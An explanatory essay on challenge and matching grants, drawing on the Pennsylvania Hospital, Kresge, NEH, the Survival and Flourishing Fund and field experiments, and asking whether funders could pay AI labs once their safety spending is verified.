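# Challenge grants and AI safety: could payment to AI labs depend on verified safety spending?

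## What a challenge grant is

A challenge grant is money that a funder promises in advance and pays only once the recipient has met a condition. Usually the recipient must raise a set sum from others, often by a set date. Foundations and governments have mostly offered such grants to universities, hospitals, museums and other charities, typically to finish paying for a building. In principle, a funder could make the same kind of promise to an AI lab, on the condition that the lab spend its own money on safety.

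In an early example, the Pennsylvania Assembly passed an act in 1751 to help found a hospital for the sick poor in Philadelphia. *Some Account of the Pennsylvania Hospital* (1754), which Benjamin Franklin printed, reproduces the act. Private contributors first had to raise a capital stock of £2,000 and show this "to the Satisfaction of the Speaker of the Assembly". The Speaker then had to sign an order for £2,000 of public money, payable in two yearly instalments. The hospital had to publish its accounts in the newspapers every year and open its books to the Assembly's inspectors.

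*Franklin's Autobiography* explains why he drafted the clause this way. Members who opposed the grant let it pass because they thought they could get credit for charity without the expense. When Franklin and his friends then asked for subscriptions, they could tell each giver that the law would double the gift. Subscriptions soon passed the target, and the hospital claimed the public money.

The promise of doubling applied only to the total, not to each pound given. If the subscription had stalled at £1,500, the donations would have brought in no public money, and donations made after it reached £2,000 brought in nothing extra. This all-or-nothing threshold distinguishes a challenge grant from several arrangements with similar names.

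### Matches, lead gifts and milestone grants

In a proportional match, the funder pays a fixed amount for each dollar the recipient raises, up to a limit. FASB's *Subtopic 958-605, Application of the Limited Discretion Indicator and Accounting for Cost-Sharing*, a staff paper from the body that writes US accounting rules, describes both forms. Some agreements entitle the recipient to money pro rata from the first dollar raised, and others only after it has raised a threshold amount. Suppose a foundation offers $100,000 and wants three dollars raised for each dollar it pays. A charity that stops at $270,000 would collect $90,000 under a proportional match and nothing under a challenge grant. The match gives the charity the same incentive throughout, about 33 cents for each dollar raised, while the challenge grant concentrates the incentive near the target, because raising the final $30,000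 brings in the whole $100,000.

The match ratio is the number of dollars the recipient must raise for each dollar of grant, so the foundation in this example has set a ratio of 3:1. Writers disagree about which number goes first. The University of Arkansas – Fort Smith's *Matching Grant Campaign Guide* uses 2:1 for a donor who gives two dollars for every dollar raised, a much more generous offer than 2:1 as used here. Ratios also vary between programmes at a single funder. The National Endowment for the Humanities, a US government agency, makes its matching awards one-to-one except in its Challenge Grants, according to its *Types of Funding*.

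An unconditional lead gift is a sum that a donor commits at the start of a campaign, whatever anyone else gives, and that the charity announces to encourage others. Rondeau and List (2008), in *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity*, call this a "challenge gift" and call a conditional gift a "matching gift". They tested both on supporters of a Canadian environmental charity and found that the challenge gift raised donations while the matching gift did not. The result is therefore evidence against conditional challenge grants, despite the similar name, because the gift that raised donations was unconditional.

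A milestone grant pays when the recipient has done something other than raise money, such as delivering a certain level of service or producing a specific outcome. The Kresge Foundation, a large private funder in Detroit, ran such a scheme from 2003 to 2009. *Kresge at 100*, a timeline of the foundation's history, records bonus grants of $150,000 or $250,000 for charities whose buildings earned the Gold or Platinum level of LEED, a rating system for green buildings. The charity paid for the greener building, and Kresge paid a fixed bonus after the outside rating confirmed the result. Kresge used the labels loosely. Its centennial report, *A Century of Impact, a Future of Opportunity* (2024), lists a one-time payment of $100,000 to colleges for reaching "a major milestone" as a challenge grant.

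### Kresge's eighty years of challenge grants

For decades, the Kresge Foundation made few grants other than challenge grants. Sebastian Kresge, whose chain of five-and-ten-cent stores later became Kmart, set up the foundation in 1924. Conditional grants are older than that. John D. Rockefeller's General Education Board, incorporated in 1903, had already required colleges to raise matching funds, as the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The General Education Board* recounts.

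The Kresge Foundation made its first two challenge grants in 1929, according to its publication *Our Origins*. The Clarke School for the Deaf in Massachusetts would receive $5,000 if it raised $2 million, or $400 for each dollar granted. A school in Kresgeville, Pennsylvania, would receive $25,000, half the cost of its building, once it had raised the other half. The first conditional grant with a specified deadline went to the College of the Ozarks in 1940, to help pay off its mortgage. By 1957 Stanley Kresge, the founder's son and the foundation's president, was telling audiences that conditional grants had been "very successful as incentives" in large campaigns.

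The mature model was strict, and applications ran to a hundred pages. David Fukuzawa, a former managing director, recalls in a Kresge Foundation article (2024) that applicants "had to have raised about a half to two-thirds" of their goal before Kresge would make a grant, and that the grant "would cap it off". The foundation paid once the applicant had raised the rest by the deadline and according to the plan in its proposal. The grant to the Albany Institute, a museum in New York State, was typical. It depended on the museum reaching its campaign goal of $12.5 million by June 1, 1999, according to Traditional Fine Arts Organization's *Milestones*. Over the programme's life, Kresge made roughly 10,000 capital challenge grants worth about $3 billion, an average of about $300,000 each.

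That large record is a poor guide to what the condition achieved. By the time Kresge got involved, an applicant had already found most of its money and planned its building. Rip Rapson, who became Kresge's president in 2006, told Moore (2008) that Kresge had been "a back-end influence" because it entered late and did not help organisations decide whether to build. Many of those 10,000 buildings would presumably have gone up anyway, but a list of successful campaigns cannot show how many.

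In 2007 the trustees decided to expand beyond capital challenge grants. They had been asking whether Kresge could do more for Detroit, and Rapson had said before they hired him that challenge grants alone would not revive a distressed city, according to Kresge Foundation's *Looking back* (2024). The foundation began to consider each project's purpose, including whether it created opportunity for people on low incomes, and added loans and other kinds of support. It moved away from challenge grants gradually. Kresge's *History of the Foundation and its Headquarters* (2016) dates the end of the model to 2008, but the centennial report counts capital challenge grants to zoos and aquariums as late as 2014.

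### What the condition is for

A funder that only wanted to support a hospital could give it money unconditionally. Trying to meet a challenge grant's condition takes the recipient time and may leave it with nothing, so a funder that sets one must expect to gain something from it.

The funder's most obvious aim is to draw in other donors. Franklin's clause gave them a reason to give, because their money would release more. Kresge's grants also served as an endorsement. When the foundation pledged $3 million in 1984 towards restoring the Statue of Liberty, the campaign's chief fundraiser, Denver Frederick, thought the signal mattered more than the money, because everyone knew how hard a Kresge grant was to get. Rapson told Moore that some other foundations skipped their own checks on any organisation that Kresge had approved. But the endorsement came from Kresge's vetting, and an unconditional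 grant after the same hundred-page application would have been just as strong an endorsement. These examples are therefore little evidence of the effect of the condition itself.

A funder can also use the condition in place of its own judgement. Kresge long prided itself on neutrality about a project's purpose. Rapson explained in a speech to private colleges, *New directions, venerable traditions*, that the foundation took a well-supported campaign as evidence that the community valued the organisation's work. He thought this a weak test because it rewarded skill at raising money. Kresge could fund a well-run campaign of very narrow importance and turn down a riskier proposal that promised far more. Rust College, a historically Black college in Mississippi where almost 90 percent of students received federal grants for low-income students, wanted help with a science building. Its request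 would have failed on fundraising grounds under the old rules, but Kresge funded it after the rules changed.

A simpler use of a challenge grant is to make sure that the project happens. A funder that holds its money until the rest of the budget has been raised avoids paying for half a library. This works well for the last funder to pay, but if every funder wants to be last, the project can stall. Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Challenge of Challenge Grants* describes a charity whose backers have each attached a matching condition, so that $60,000 of approved grants is held up until the charity receives a final $10,000 in cash. After months of successful fundraising, the project itself has made no progress.

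Kresge came to care most about the recipient's ability to raise money in future. Its reviewers asked how many new donors an applicant was approaching and how it would turn them into regular supporters. But Rapson told Moore that the foundation had measured success by whether the building got built, and had "no empirical basis" for concluding that organisations came out stronger. He was even more doubtful about rich recipients. In his speech he asked whether a challenge grant could plausibly strengthen a private university that was in the middle of a billion-dollar campaign and already had scores of fundraisers. He told Moore that after one talk to fundraisers from about 80 colleges, roughly 30 people came up and agreed that they no longer needed Kresge's money as they once had. Rapson was arguing for change, so his count deserves some caution, though these people had good reason to disagree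 with him.

A challenge grant may also change which projects the recipient does first. Robert Bothwell, who directed a group that monitors US foundations, told Education Week (1994) that his own organisation had put off a project until a challenge grant led it to make the project a priority, and that it never regretted doing so. He warned that a challenge grant is likely to work only if the organisation wants to do the project anyway and has a say in how the funder structures the match.

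### The version for an AI lab

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Safety spending is the money such a company spends on making its AI systems safe. It includes pay for researchers who study how models misbehave, the cost of the computing power they use, and fees to outside testers. People disagree about what counts as safety spending, partly because work that makes a model safer can also make it a better product.

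In the lab version of a challenge grant, a funder promises money to a frontier lab and pays when an independent party confirms that the lab has spent a set amount on safety. The lab raises nothing from outsiders. The FASB staff paper calls this kind of arrangement cost sharing, in which the recipient spends its own resources on the funded activity, and notes that the recipient often already has those resources when it signs. No known funder runs such a scheme for AI labs, so the evidence for or against it has to come from programmes that resemble it in some respect.

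The condition loses much of its purpose when the lab meets it with its own money instead of outside donations. It no longer attracts other donors or builds up a fundraising office, and the lab's spending shows only that the lab values the work or the grant. The remaining effect is the one Bothwell described, in which the promise of money moves a project up the recipient's list of priorities. His warning also applies, since a lab that already wants to do the safety work might well do it without being paid.

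Any such scheme needs a condition, a rule for what counts towards meeting it, a way of measuring the result, someone to certify it, a payment schedule and a reward large enough to matter. The Pennsylvania Assembly put all six in a single clause.

| Part | Pennsylvania Hospital, 1751 | Safety spending at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Contributors raise £2,000 | The lab spends a set amount on safety |
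| Counting rule | Gifts to a capital stock whose yearly income pays for patients' care | Which staff, computing and outside fees count, and above what starting level |
| Measurement | The value of the stock | Figures drawn from the lab's payroll, computing and purchasing records |
| Certifier | The Speaker of the Assembly, which was itself the funder | An independent party that the funder trusts |
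| Payment schedule | Two yearly payments | One payment, or several that each need their own proof |
| Reward | £2,000, equal to the sum that the act required contributors to raise | A sum large enough to alter the lab's budget |

The reward is the easiest part of a challenge grant to neglect. The Assembly's £2,000 equaled the full amount the hospital's contributors had to raise. Kresge's $5,000 to the Clarke School was 0.25% of the $2 million the school had to raise, and it probably didn't determine whether the campaign succeeded.

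## What counts toward the match and how payment is released

The Pennsylvania Assembly needed only one clause, but the rules of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) run to about twenty pages because the agency had to decide in advance whether and how to count gift-shop profits, donated land, promises in wills and anything else a charity might hope to include. An AI lab's spending would raise difficult cases of its own, so NEH's decisions are a useful place to start.

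Guidance from August 2018 (NEH, 2018) covers infrastructure and capacity-building grants awarded from 2018 through January 31, 2022. It includes a sample schedule for an offer of $300,000 at a match ratio of 3:1. A history museum that accepted such an offer to renovate its galleries would have to raise $900,000 from non-federal sources and spend the full $1.2 million on the renovation before the grant period ended.

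### The payment schedule

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEH pays | $25,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $75,000 | nothing | $300,000 |
| Museum raises | $75,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 | $900,000 |

For three years, NEH pays one dollar for every three that the museum raises. In the fourth year it pays one for one. By the end of that year the museum has collected the full $300,000 after raising only $750,000, and the last $150,000 of the match brings in no more federal money. NEH makes no payments in the fifth year so that recipients have time to finish the match and collect outstanding pledges.

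This removes the reward at the point where an ordinary challenge grant concentrates it. The museum keeps fundraising in year five because a recipient that misses its final target has to return some of the federal money. NEH gives no formula for the refund, but if it followed the 3:1 ratio, a museum that raised nothing in the last year would owe $50,000. The museum might struggle to find that money if it had already spent the grant on its galleries.

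A recipient that falls short in an earlier year can still claim part of that year's money by proving part of the match. If the museum raised $240,000 of the $300,000 due in year two, it could draw $80,000. NEH might then cancel the other $20,000, and the museum's overall target would fall by $60,000 to keep the ratio the same. The museum could also ask for more time at least a month before the deadline, but NEH can move money into a later fiscal year only if its own budget allows. In practice the grant is a proportional match with a yearly limit, unlike the all-or-nothing threshold in Franklin's clause.

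### Which gifts count

The fundraising window opens five months before the application deadline and closes on the last day of the grant. A gift can therefore count even if it arrived before NEH read the application.

NEH divides gifts into restricted ones, which the donor gives for a particular purpose, and unrestricted ones, which the recipient can use as it likes. A restricted gift counts if the donor knew its purpose and gave it in response to the challenge grant, in anticipation of it, or for the same purpose. For gifts of $5,000 or more, the museum needs a letter from the donor. For smaller gifts, a fundraising leaflet or telethon script that explained how the money would be used is enough. This evidence establishes what the donor knew, but a trustee who had always intended to pay for new galleries would pass the test as easily as someone the grant had persuaded.

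NEH sets a tighter limit on unrestricted gifts, in-kind gifts (goods or services instead of money) and earned income, such as the profits of a museum shop. Together they can't exceed the federal share of the grant, so the museum can use them for at most $300,000 of its match. The other $600,000 has to come from restricted gifts, mostly in cash. The limit has no effect in a 1:1 grant, which NEH offers to historically Black colleges, tribal colleges and some other institutions, because the federal share equals the whole match.

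Several smaller rules stop a recipient from inflating the figures. Only the profit from shop sales counts, and only if customers could see that their purchase supported the project. A $100 membership that comes with a $30 magazine subscription counts as $70. Donated labour counts at its hourly market value if NEH approves it in advance. Contractor discounts never count, presumably because a contractor can quote a high price and then reduce it.

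NEH counts state or local government money toward the match only above the amount the institution normally receives. It applies no such baseline to private donors. A patron who gives the museum $20,000 every year can put this year's gift toward the renovation, and the museum can count all of it.

NEH pays before the recipient has the money only when the gift is a pledge. It can release federal funds as soon as the museum reports a written, legally binding promise, but the donor must pay, and the museum must spend the money, before the grant ends. If the donor defaults, the museum can enforce the pledge, substitute another eligible gift or return the federal money that the pledge released. A promise in a will doesn't qualify as a pledge. NEH counts a bequest only once the donor has died and the amount is certain.

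### Proof, review and audit

To draw its money, the museum submits a form certifying that it has met some or all of the condition. The form lists new gifts by type of donor and adds them to the total so far. Recipients must certify at least once a year and may do so as often as monthly, in amounts of at least $5,000. They keep most donors' letters on file and send NEH documents only for cash gifts of more than $25,000 from a single donor, or for unusual gifts such as land. NEH's Office of Grant Management reviews the claim and issues a notice that commits the federal money. The museum can then request payment.

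The museum itself certifies its matching gifts. NEH staff check its paperwork, but the rules don't require an outside accountant to examine the books before the money is released. An audit may follow, and recipients have to keep their records for three years after the final financial report. Under an older NEH audit guide, from around 2008, the auditor compares the certified total with the recipient's ledger and picks out individual gifts of $1,000 or more. Each restricted gift in this sample needs a donor's letter that mentions the grant and is dated within the grant period. The auditor also traces pledges to cash receipts, in case the recipient has counted the same money both as a pledge and as a payment.

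These checks are fairly cheap because most of the evidence comes from outside the museum. An auditor can confirm a letter with the donor who wrote it and a payment with the bank that processed it. A lab's record of its own staff time would have no outside party to confirm it.

The final report is due within 120 days of the end of the grant, or 90 days for awards made before November 12, 2020. In the report, the museum accounts for the money it raised and spent, and confirms that donors have paid every pledge or that it has replaced any unpaid ones. NEH also asks it to discuss the "leveraging effect" of the challenge, though the answer is weak evidence because it comes from a grateful recipient.

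### Later rules and the end of the programme

NEH (2022) revised the rules for offers made from February 1, 2022. The new sample schedule keeps the $300,000 grant and $900,000 match but drops the fifth year. The museum would have to raise $225,000 in year four to collect its last $75,000, so NEH would no longer pay out the grant faster than the museum raised the match. NEH also made July 31 the yearly deadline for certification. A recipient that is behind can ask by May 31 to carry its target over to the next year. NEH also tightened the proof of intent, so a receipt from the museum no longer shows that the donor knew about the grant. The rules state that an offer is not an award. NEH can withdraw an offer if the fundraising goes badly, and the recipient can't appeal.

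The programme has since closed to new applicants. Its last deadline was May 17, 2023, according to *Infrastructure and Capacity Building Challenge Grants*, a summary by Grants Office, a firm that helps organisations apply for grants. Projects from that round had to start between March and June 2024 and could run for up to five years, so some grants may remain active until 2029.

Other challenge grants ended early. Colorado State University had a $500,000 challenge grant at 3:1 for a humanities centre, and learned by email in April 2025 that NEH had terminated it. Greg Dickinson, the centre's director, told Westword, a Denver newspaper, that the university had raised enough to request $200,000 but had not yet received anything. At 3:1, it would have had to raise about $600,000 in gifts to request that amount. A judge ruled the following year that the government's mass termination of grants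 was unlawful, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026), and NEH has posted information for recipients about reinstatement. Recipients of challenge grants have to meet the conditions before they are paid, so they may go unpaid if the funder changes its mind.

NEH now offers matching money for endowments instead of buildings. The current round of the new programme pays up to $3 million at 1:1 and has a deadline of January 13, 2027, according to NEH's *Endowments for Advancing the Humanities*. Recipients have up to three years to raise their half and can ask once for a fourth year. The guidance from NEH (2025) restores a threshold, so a recipient must certify at least $500,000 by the end of the period to receive anything. A recipient that certifies exactly $500,000 gets $500,000, even if NEH had offered far more.

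### The recipient's own money

A scheme that paid an AI lab for its own safety spending would have to accept the kind of money NEH's challenge grants ruled out. In 2018 NEH called it "inappropriate" for an institution to meet its match by shifting internal budgets, selling assets it already owned or reallocating internal funds. Income from an existing endowment and interest on the matching gifts didn't count either.

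NEH illustrates the ban with an imaginary University X, which has a challenge grant for a humanities computer centre. The University X Foundation, which exists only to support the university, offers $400,000 of its own assets, which it normally spends on special projects on campus. NEH disallows all of it because the foundation has a stake in the university and the money would in effect be an internal transfer. In a second example, NEH accepts $100,000 that the foundation can trace to an outsider, Donor Z, who gave it during the fundraising window. The money counts as a restricted gift if Donor Z signs a letter agreeing to the use. Otherwise it counts as an unrestricted gift, subject to the limit.

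Both sums reach the university through the same foundation and would buy the same computers, but NEH considers where the money originally came from. The $400,000 was already set aside for the university's benefit, so counting it would let the university collect federal money without raising any new money.

The ban has gaps. Shop profits count up to the limit, even though they are a museum's own revenue. A museum can also move unrestricted gifts from its general operating fund to the match, provided they arrived during the window. If it receives $60,000 of such gifts in an ordinary year, it could reach the $300,000 limit in five years without finding a new donor. This is close to the budget shift that NEH set out to prevent, which may be why NEH limits these gifts.

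NEH kept the ban in 2022, with the same $400,000 example, but later dropped it for the endowment programme. For awards issued from November 1, 2025, NEH defines a gift as outside non-federal money "or the recipient's own institutional funds". Operating funds and money from the recipient's own foundation both count, so University X could now use its foundation's $400,000 to match an endowment grant.

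NEH doesn't explain the reversal, but the new programme has a safeguard that the old one lacked. The recipient must deposit its half in cash, in a separate fund alongside the federal money, and may spend only the income for 20 years. Unpaid pledges and in-kind gifts don't count. A university that moves $1 million from its reserves into this fund can't use it for anything else for two decades. Under the old programme, a university's own money might have gone into a building that it was about to pay for anyway. Even so, the lock-up doesn't show whether a university created its endowment because of the grant or had already planned to.

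NEH's *Endowment Certification of Gifts* (2025) is still inconsistent about recipients' own funds. It has an administrator certify that the total consists of gifts "donated to my organization", but the instructions tell recipients to enter their own institutional funds under "Other".

### Kresge's two lists and Mott's three facts

Under the Kresge Foundation's *A Guide to the Challenge Grant* (2011), charities could count their own money only before the award. Until then, they could also count nearly anything else that would help pay for the building, including long-term loans, unsolicited gifts and bequests already in probate. After the award, they could count only gifts that came from direct appeals for the campaign, and government grants could not supply a substantial share of the money counted.

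A charity planning a $10 million building might put in $3 million from reserves, borrow $2 million and raise $3 million in gifts before Kresge awards it $500,000. To receive the grant, it must raise the remaining $1.5 million from donors. The $3 million from reserves helps show that the project is viable but doesn't count toward this condition. This prevents the charity from meeting the condition by moving money between accounts after it hears from Kresge. However, it could still wait until after the award to ask its most dependable donors.

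Kresge also gave donors more time than NEH did to pay their pledges. They had up to five years after the campaign ended, so a charity could reach its target while much of the money was still only promised.

Some funders have far fewer rules. According to the Mott Foundation's *Matching Grants*, this private foundation in Michigan occasionally asks a recipient to match its money at a fixed rate, such as two dollars raised for each dollar granted, to broaden the recipient's base of support. It usually wants cash instead of pledges, and it pays once the recipient has verified in writing the source, date and amount of the matching contribution. These details show whether the money came from outside, arrived in time and was enough. Mott doesn't ask for evidence of what the donor intended, a subject that takes up much of NEH's guidance.

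### Matching Pledges for AI safety nonprofits

A similar scheme already operates in AI safety, though it pays nonprofits and matches the donations they raise. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, the fund runs grant rounds for wealthy funders. In 2024 the only funder was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Advisers called recommenders evaluate applicants, and an algorithm uses their evaluations to recommend grants. An applicant can choose to receive part of its grant as a Matching Pledge, which pays out only as the applicant raises donations elsewhere. In return, the algorithm gives its application more weight.

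Applicants propose most of the terms, including the rate, the deadline and the amount of outside money they hope to have matched. The fund expresses the rate as grant dollars per dollar raised, the reverse of NEH's order. At a rate of 2x, the fund pays two dollars for each dollar raised, and at 0.25x it pays 25 cents, the same as NEH's 4:1. Applicants who choose a low rate have to raise more to claim the full pledge, but the algorithm gives them more weight because each pledged dollar should bring in more from others.

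The fund gives the example of a Beta Institute that wants its first $35,000 as an ordinary grant, proposes a rate of 2x and aims to raise $50,000. The largest pledge it can receive is therefore $100,000. How much of its funding is conditional depends on the total that the algorithm recommends:

| Total recommended | Ordinary grant | Matching Pledge | Donations needed to claim the full pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
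| $20,000 | $20,000 | none | none |
| $100,000 | $35,000 | $65,000 | $32,500 |
| $250,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

In the largest case, the institute receives 60% of the money whether or not it raises anything. The pledge puts part of a grant at risk but leaves the organisation enough to keep operating, which a pure challenge grant can't do.

After each quarter, the recipient can email copies of its donor acknowledgments to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which checks the donations before the funder pays. Each claim must be worth at least $10,000 in matching money, which requires $5,000 in donations at a 2x match rate, $10,000 at 1x or $40,000 at 0.25x. Above this minimum, the fund matches whatever the recipient has raised, so a recipient that raises half of its target still receives half of the pledge.

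The fund is stricter than NEH about timing and much looser about donors' intent. Donations count only if the money arrives after the fund announces the pledge and before the deadline. But the donor needn't have heard of the pledge, and a gift promised months earlier counts if the money arrives within that period. An organisation that expects a pledge therefore has good reason to ask its regular donors to hold their gifts until the announcement.

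Money from the round's own funders doesn't count, even if it passes through another organisation they support. Applicants can also exclude other donors. A nonprofit that depends on one large donor might exclude that donor so that it has to find new ones. This addresses the problem of the museum's loyal patron, which NEH's rules don't address, but only for applicants who choose to make their own fundraising harder.

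AI Safety Camp, which runs a remote programme for people new to AI safety research, has used one of these pledges. It told supporters that the fund would match donations 1:1 through March 31, 2026, with up to $50,000 still available. Donors had to email their receipts and agree to let the fund contact them, so here too the check relies on someone outside the organisation who can confirm the payment.

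Matching Pledges are not legally binding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes them as a strong intention, subject to the funder's final approval, and warns that logistical difficulties or problems found during its checks could stop a payment. A small nonprofit may accept such a promise from a funder it knows, but a company deciding whether to move millions of dollars between budgets would probably want a contract.

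None of these programmes requires an independent party to certify the match before the funder pays. The recipient claims the match, and the funder or its staff do any checking before payment.

| Programme | Condition | Eligible money | Proof | Certifier | If the recipient falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEH challenge grants, awarded 2018 to January 2022 | Usually $3 or $4 raised per $1 of grant, with yearly targets | Outside gifts and binding pledges; limited in-kind gifts, unrestricted gifts and earned income; no internal funds | Certification form and donor letters; later audit possible | The recipient, with review by NEH's grants office | Loses some of that year's money, gets an extension, or refunds money in the final year |
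| NEH endowment awards, from November 2025 | $1 certified per $1 of grant | Cash only, including the recipient's own | Certification form, with documents for gifts over $50,000 | The recipient, with review by NEH | Gets nothing below $500,000; above that, NEH pays the amount certified |
| Kresge challenge grants, 2011 guide | Raise the rest of the campaign goal by a deadline | After the award, gifts from direct appeals; no internal funds or loans | Chart of gifts by size and source with the application | None named in the guide | Kresge pays only when the recipient meets the conditions |
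| Mott matching grants | Match the grant at a fixed rate | Usually cash, not pledges | Written statement of source, date and amount | The recipient | Mott withholds payment |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund Matching Pledges | Raise outside donations at a rate the applicant proposes | Money received after the announcement, except from the round's funders and excluded donors | Donor acknowledgments, each quarter | The fund checks; the funder gives final approval | Gets a partial match, if the claim reaches $10,000 |

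## Whether the condition brings in new money

Economists have tested whether a match brings in money that donors would otherwise have kept. They sent different versions of the same appeal to randomly chosen groups of donors and compared what each group gave.

A match can appear to succeed because more people give, because each donor gives more of their own money, or because the charity receives more in total once the funder has paid. Suppose 100 people would give $50 each without a match, and a funder then matches them 1:1. If nobody changes their behaviour, the charity's receipts still double from $5,000 to $10,000, and the funder supplies the entire increase. The match brings in new money only if donors as a group give more of their own.

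### More donors, but not larger gifts

In August 2005 an American civil liberties nonprofit wrote to 50,083 past donors. For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, Karlan and List (2007) randomly assigned two thirds of them to receive a letter in which an anonymous member offered to add $1, $2 or $3 to each dollar they gave. The others received the same letter without the offer.

The offer raised donors' own giving by 19%, from 81 to 97 cents per letter. The whole gain came from extra donors, as the share of people who gave rose from 1.8% to 2.2% while the average gift did not grow ($43.87 with the offer and $45.54 without). Including the match, the charity received $2.90 per letter, more than three times as much as without the offer, but $1.93 of that came from the matching donor.

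A higher match rate did not attract more money in this appeal, contrary to the advice in fundraising manuals. Donors gave 94 cents per letter when the funder added $1 for each dollar given, $1.03 when it added $2 and 94 cents when it added $3. The funder paid more at the higher rates, so on these figures each dollar of match brought in about 13 cents of new money at the lowest rate and about 4 cents at the highest.

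Nearly all of the effect came from states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, where the offer raised donors' own giving by 55%, so the overall 19% increase may not hold even for another American charity. A later trial with nearly 20,000 past donors found only weak evidence that matching worked (Karlan, List and Shafir, 2011, *Small matches and charitable giving*). The offer tended to encourage active supporters, while people who had stopped giving ignored it or gave less.

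### A match compared with an unconditional gift

People who received the civil liberties letters learned that a large donor backed the cause and would multiply their gift, and either fact might have persuaded them to give. Huck and Rasul (2010), in *Matched Fundraising*, separated the two in an appeal by the Bavarian State Opera in Munich to fund opera workshops for disadvantaged children. In June 2006 the opera sent its customers four versions of a letter, each to about 3,700 to 3,800 people. Three versions mentioned a donor with €60,000 to give, but only two of them made that money depend on other people's gifts.

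| What the letter offered | Share who gave | Average own gift | Donors' own money | Including the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No large donor mentioned | 3.7% | €74 | €10,550 | €10,550 |
| €60,000 already given, no condition | 3.5% | €132 | €17,416 | €17,416 (plus the €60,000) |
| 50 cents added to each euro | 4.2% | €101 | €15,705 | €23,558 |
| €1 added to each euro | 4.2% | €92 | €14,310 | €28,620 |

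The small differences in how many people gave could be due to chance, but the unconditional donation raised the size of gifts by 78%. Both matches brought in more of donors' own money than the letter that mentioned no donor, but less than the unconditional donation. Donors paid 18% less with the full match than when the €60,000 was already certain.

Whether the match looks like a success depends on the alternative. It did better than no grant, which is the comparison Karlan and List made, but worse than giving the opera the money outright. A funder who has already decided to spend the money is choosing between the match and the outright gift.

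Huck and Rasul suggest some reasons why charities still use matches. Large donors may prefer to give to charities that offer them, and few charities test the alternatives. A donor who is unsure about a project can also base the decision on whether other people give, as Kresge used to do.

The donor's identity seems to matter too. Karlan and List (2014), in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People’s Donations*, found that an international development charity raised more when it named the Gates Foundation as the matching donor than when the donor was anonymous. The effect continued after the match ended, which suggests that people took the foundation's support as a sign that the charity was good.

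Of these mail appeals, Rondeau and List's with the Sierra Club of Canada comes closest to a true challenge grant, because it had a threshold. The club asked four groups of 750 supporters to fund an education programme, and promised to refund everyone if it missed its target. For two of the groups, the target was $5,000. The club told one that a donor had already committed $2,500, and the other that the donor would match the first $2,500 of gifts. Either way, the programme would go ahead only if supporters gave $2,500 themselves.

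Supporters gave $1,620 after the first letter and $1,235 after the second, compared with $1,375 when the letter gave the same target but mentioned no donor. No group reached its target. Only 30 to 37 people in each group gave anything, so the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. The trial is much weaker evidence against conditional grants than its headline result suggests.

The size of the target had a clearer effect. Among people who were not told of a large donor, the average gift was $45.83 towards a $5,000 target and $27.79 towards a $2,500 one. Rondeau and List think supporters may have taken the higher target as a sign of a better programme. They also ran a laboratory version in which students could each put up to $12 into a group fund that paid out only above a threshold. Students contributed $5.76 on average with a match and $7.53 without one. The students already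 knew what the fund was worth to them, so they could learn nothing about its quality from an outside donor's support.

### Matches that depend on other donors

In most of these trials, donors could expect their gifts to be matched. In *Contingent Match Incentives Increase Donations*, Anik, Norton and Ariely tested a match that might never be paid. They worked with GlobalGiving, a website that collects donations for projects around the world, and randomly showed 12,769 donors one of seven checkout pages in the winter of 2011–12. Four of the pages each promised to match new monthly donations only if a set share of that day's donors (25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) signed up to give monthly.

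The 75% condition worked best. Of the donors who saw it, 4.73% switched to monthly giving, compared with 3.31% of those who saw the ordinary page and 3.08% of those who were promised a guaranteed match. The other three thresholds did no better than the ordinary page. In a follow-up survey, people took a 75% target as a sign that many others would join and thought it was achievable, while 100% seemed unrealistic.

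Fewer than 5% of donors signed up, far short of the target, so the matching donor would have owed nothing under the terms of the offer. Anik and colleagues acknowledge that a much lower threshold might work better if donors knew how few people normally sign up. Gee and Schreck found that people are more likely to give when they think their own gift will help secure the matching money, a belief that also depends on what they expect others to do.

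### The pooled results

Goswami and Urminsky call the evidence on matching "extremely mixed". The most recent attempt to combine it is *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025; analysis revised July 2026), which collects 137 estimates from 26 experimental papers. The estimates measure how giving responds to its price, meaning what a donor pays for each dollar the charity receives. A 1:1 match cuts that price from $1 to 50 cents. The elasticity is the proportional change in giving divided by the proportional change in price, and it is negative when people give more as the price falls.

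The pooled elasticity of a charity's total receipts under matching is −2.44, but much of that response is the funder's own money. If donors ignored a 1:1 match and gave what they had already planned to, receipts would rise by 100% while the price of giving fell by 50%, and the elasticity would be −2.

For donors' own giving, the simple average under matching is −0.63, which would mean that donors give about 30% more in response to a 1:1 match. That is probably too optimistic for a real appeal. Clochard and colleagues found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that striking results are published more often than dull ones. In 15 of the 28 studies in these papers, participants donated money that the experimenters had just given them. The analysis also leaves out matches with a threshold, so it doesn't show whether an all-or-nothing condition works better.

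### Five weeks to find $130 million

The Investing in Innovation (i3) programme tried a matching condition on a far larger scale. In August 2010 the US Department of Education chose 49 school districts, universities and nonprofits to share $650 million, and gave them about five weeks to find private money worth 20% of their grants. *Some i3 Winners Still Scrambling for Grant Match* (Klein and Aarons, 2010) reported a few days before the deadline that many foundations had turned winners away because the projects didn't fit their priorities, and that some foundation staff were on holiday. At Ohio State University, a professor and five colleagues had done nothing but look for matching money for five weeks.

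Some of the matching money was plainly not a response to the condition. A centre at Johns Hopkins University had its full $6 million match from the PepsiCo Foundation before it applied. The Niswonger Foundation in Tennessee covered about half its match with private funds it already held. *Matching Funds Fail to Materialize for Some i3 Grantees* (Tomassini, 2012) reports that Success for All, a school-improvement organisation in Baltimore, needed a $10 million match and put in $6.8 million itself. The rules required the match to come from a private source, but that source could be the grantee itself, so other funders had to supply only $3.2 million, or 6.4% of the $50 million grant.

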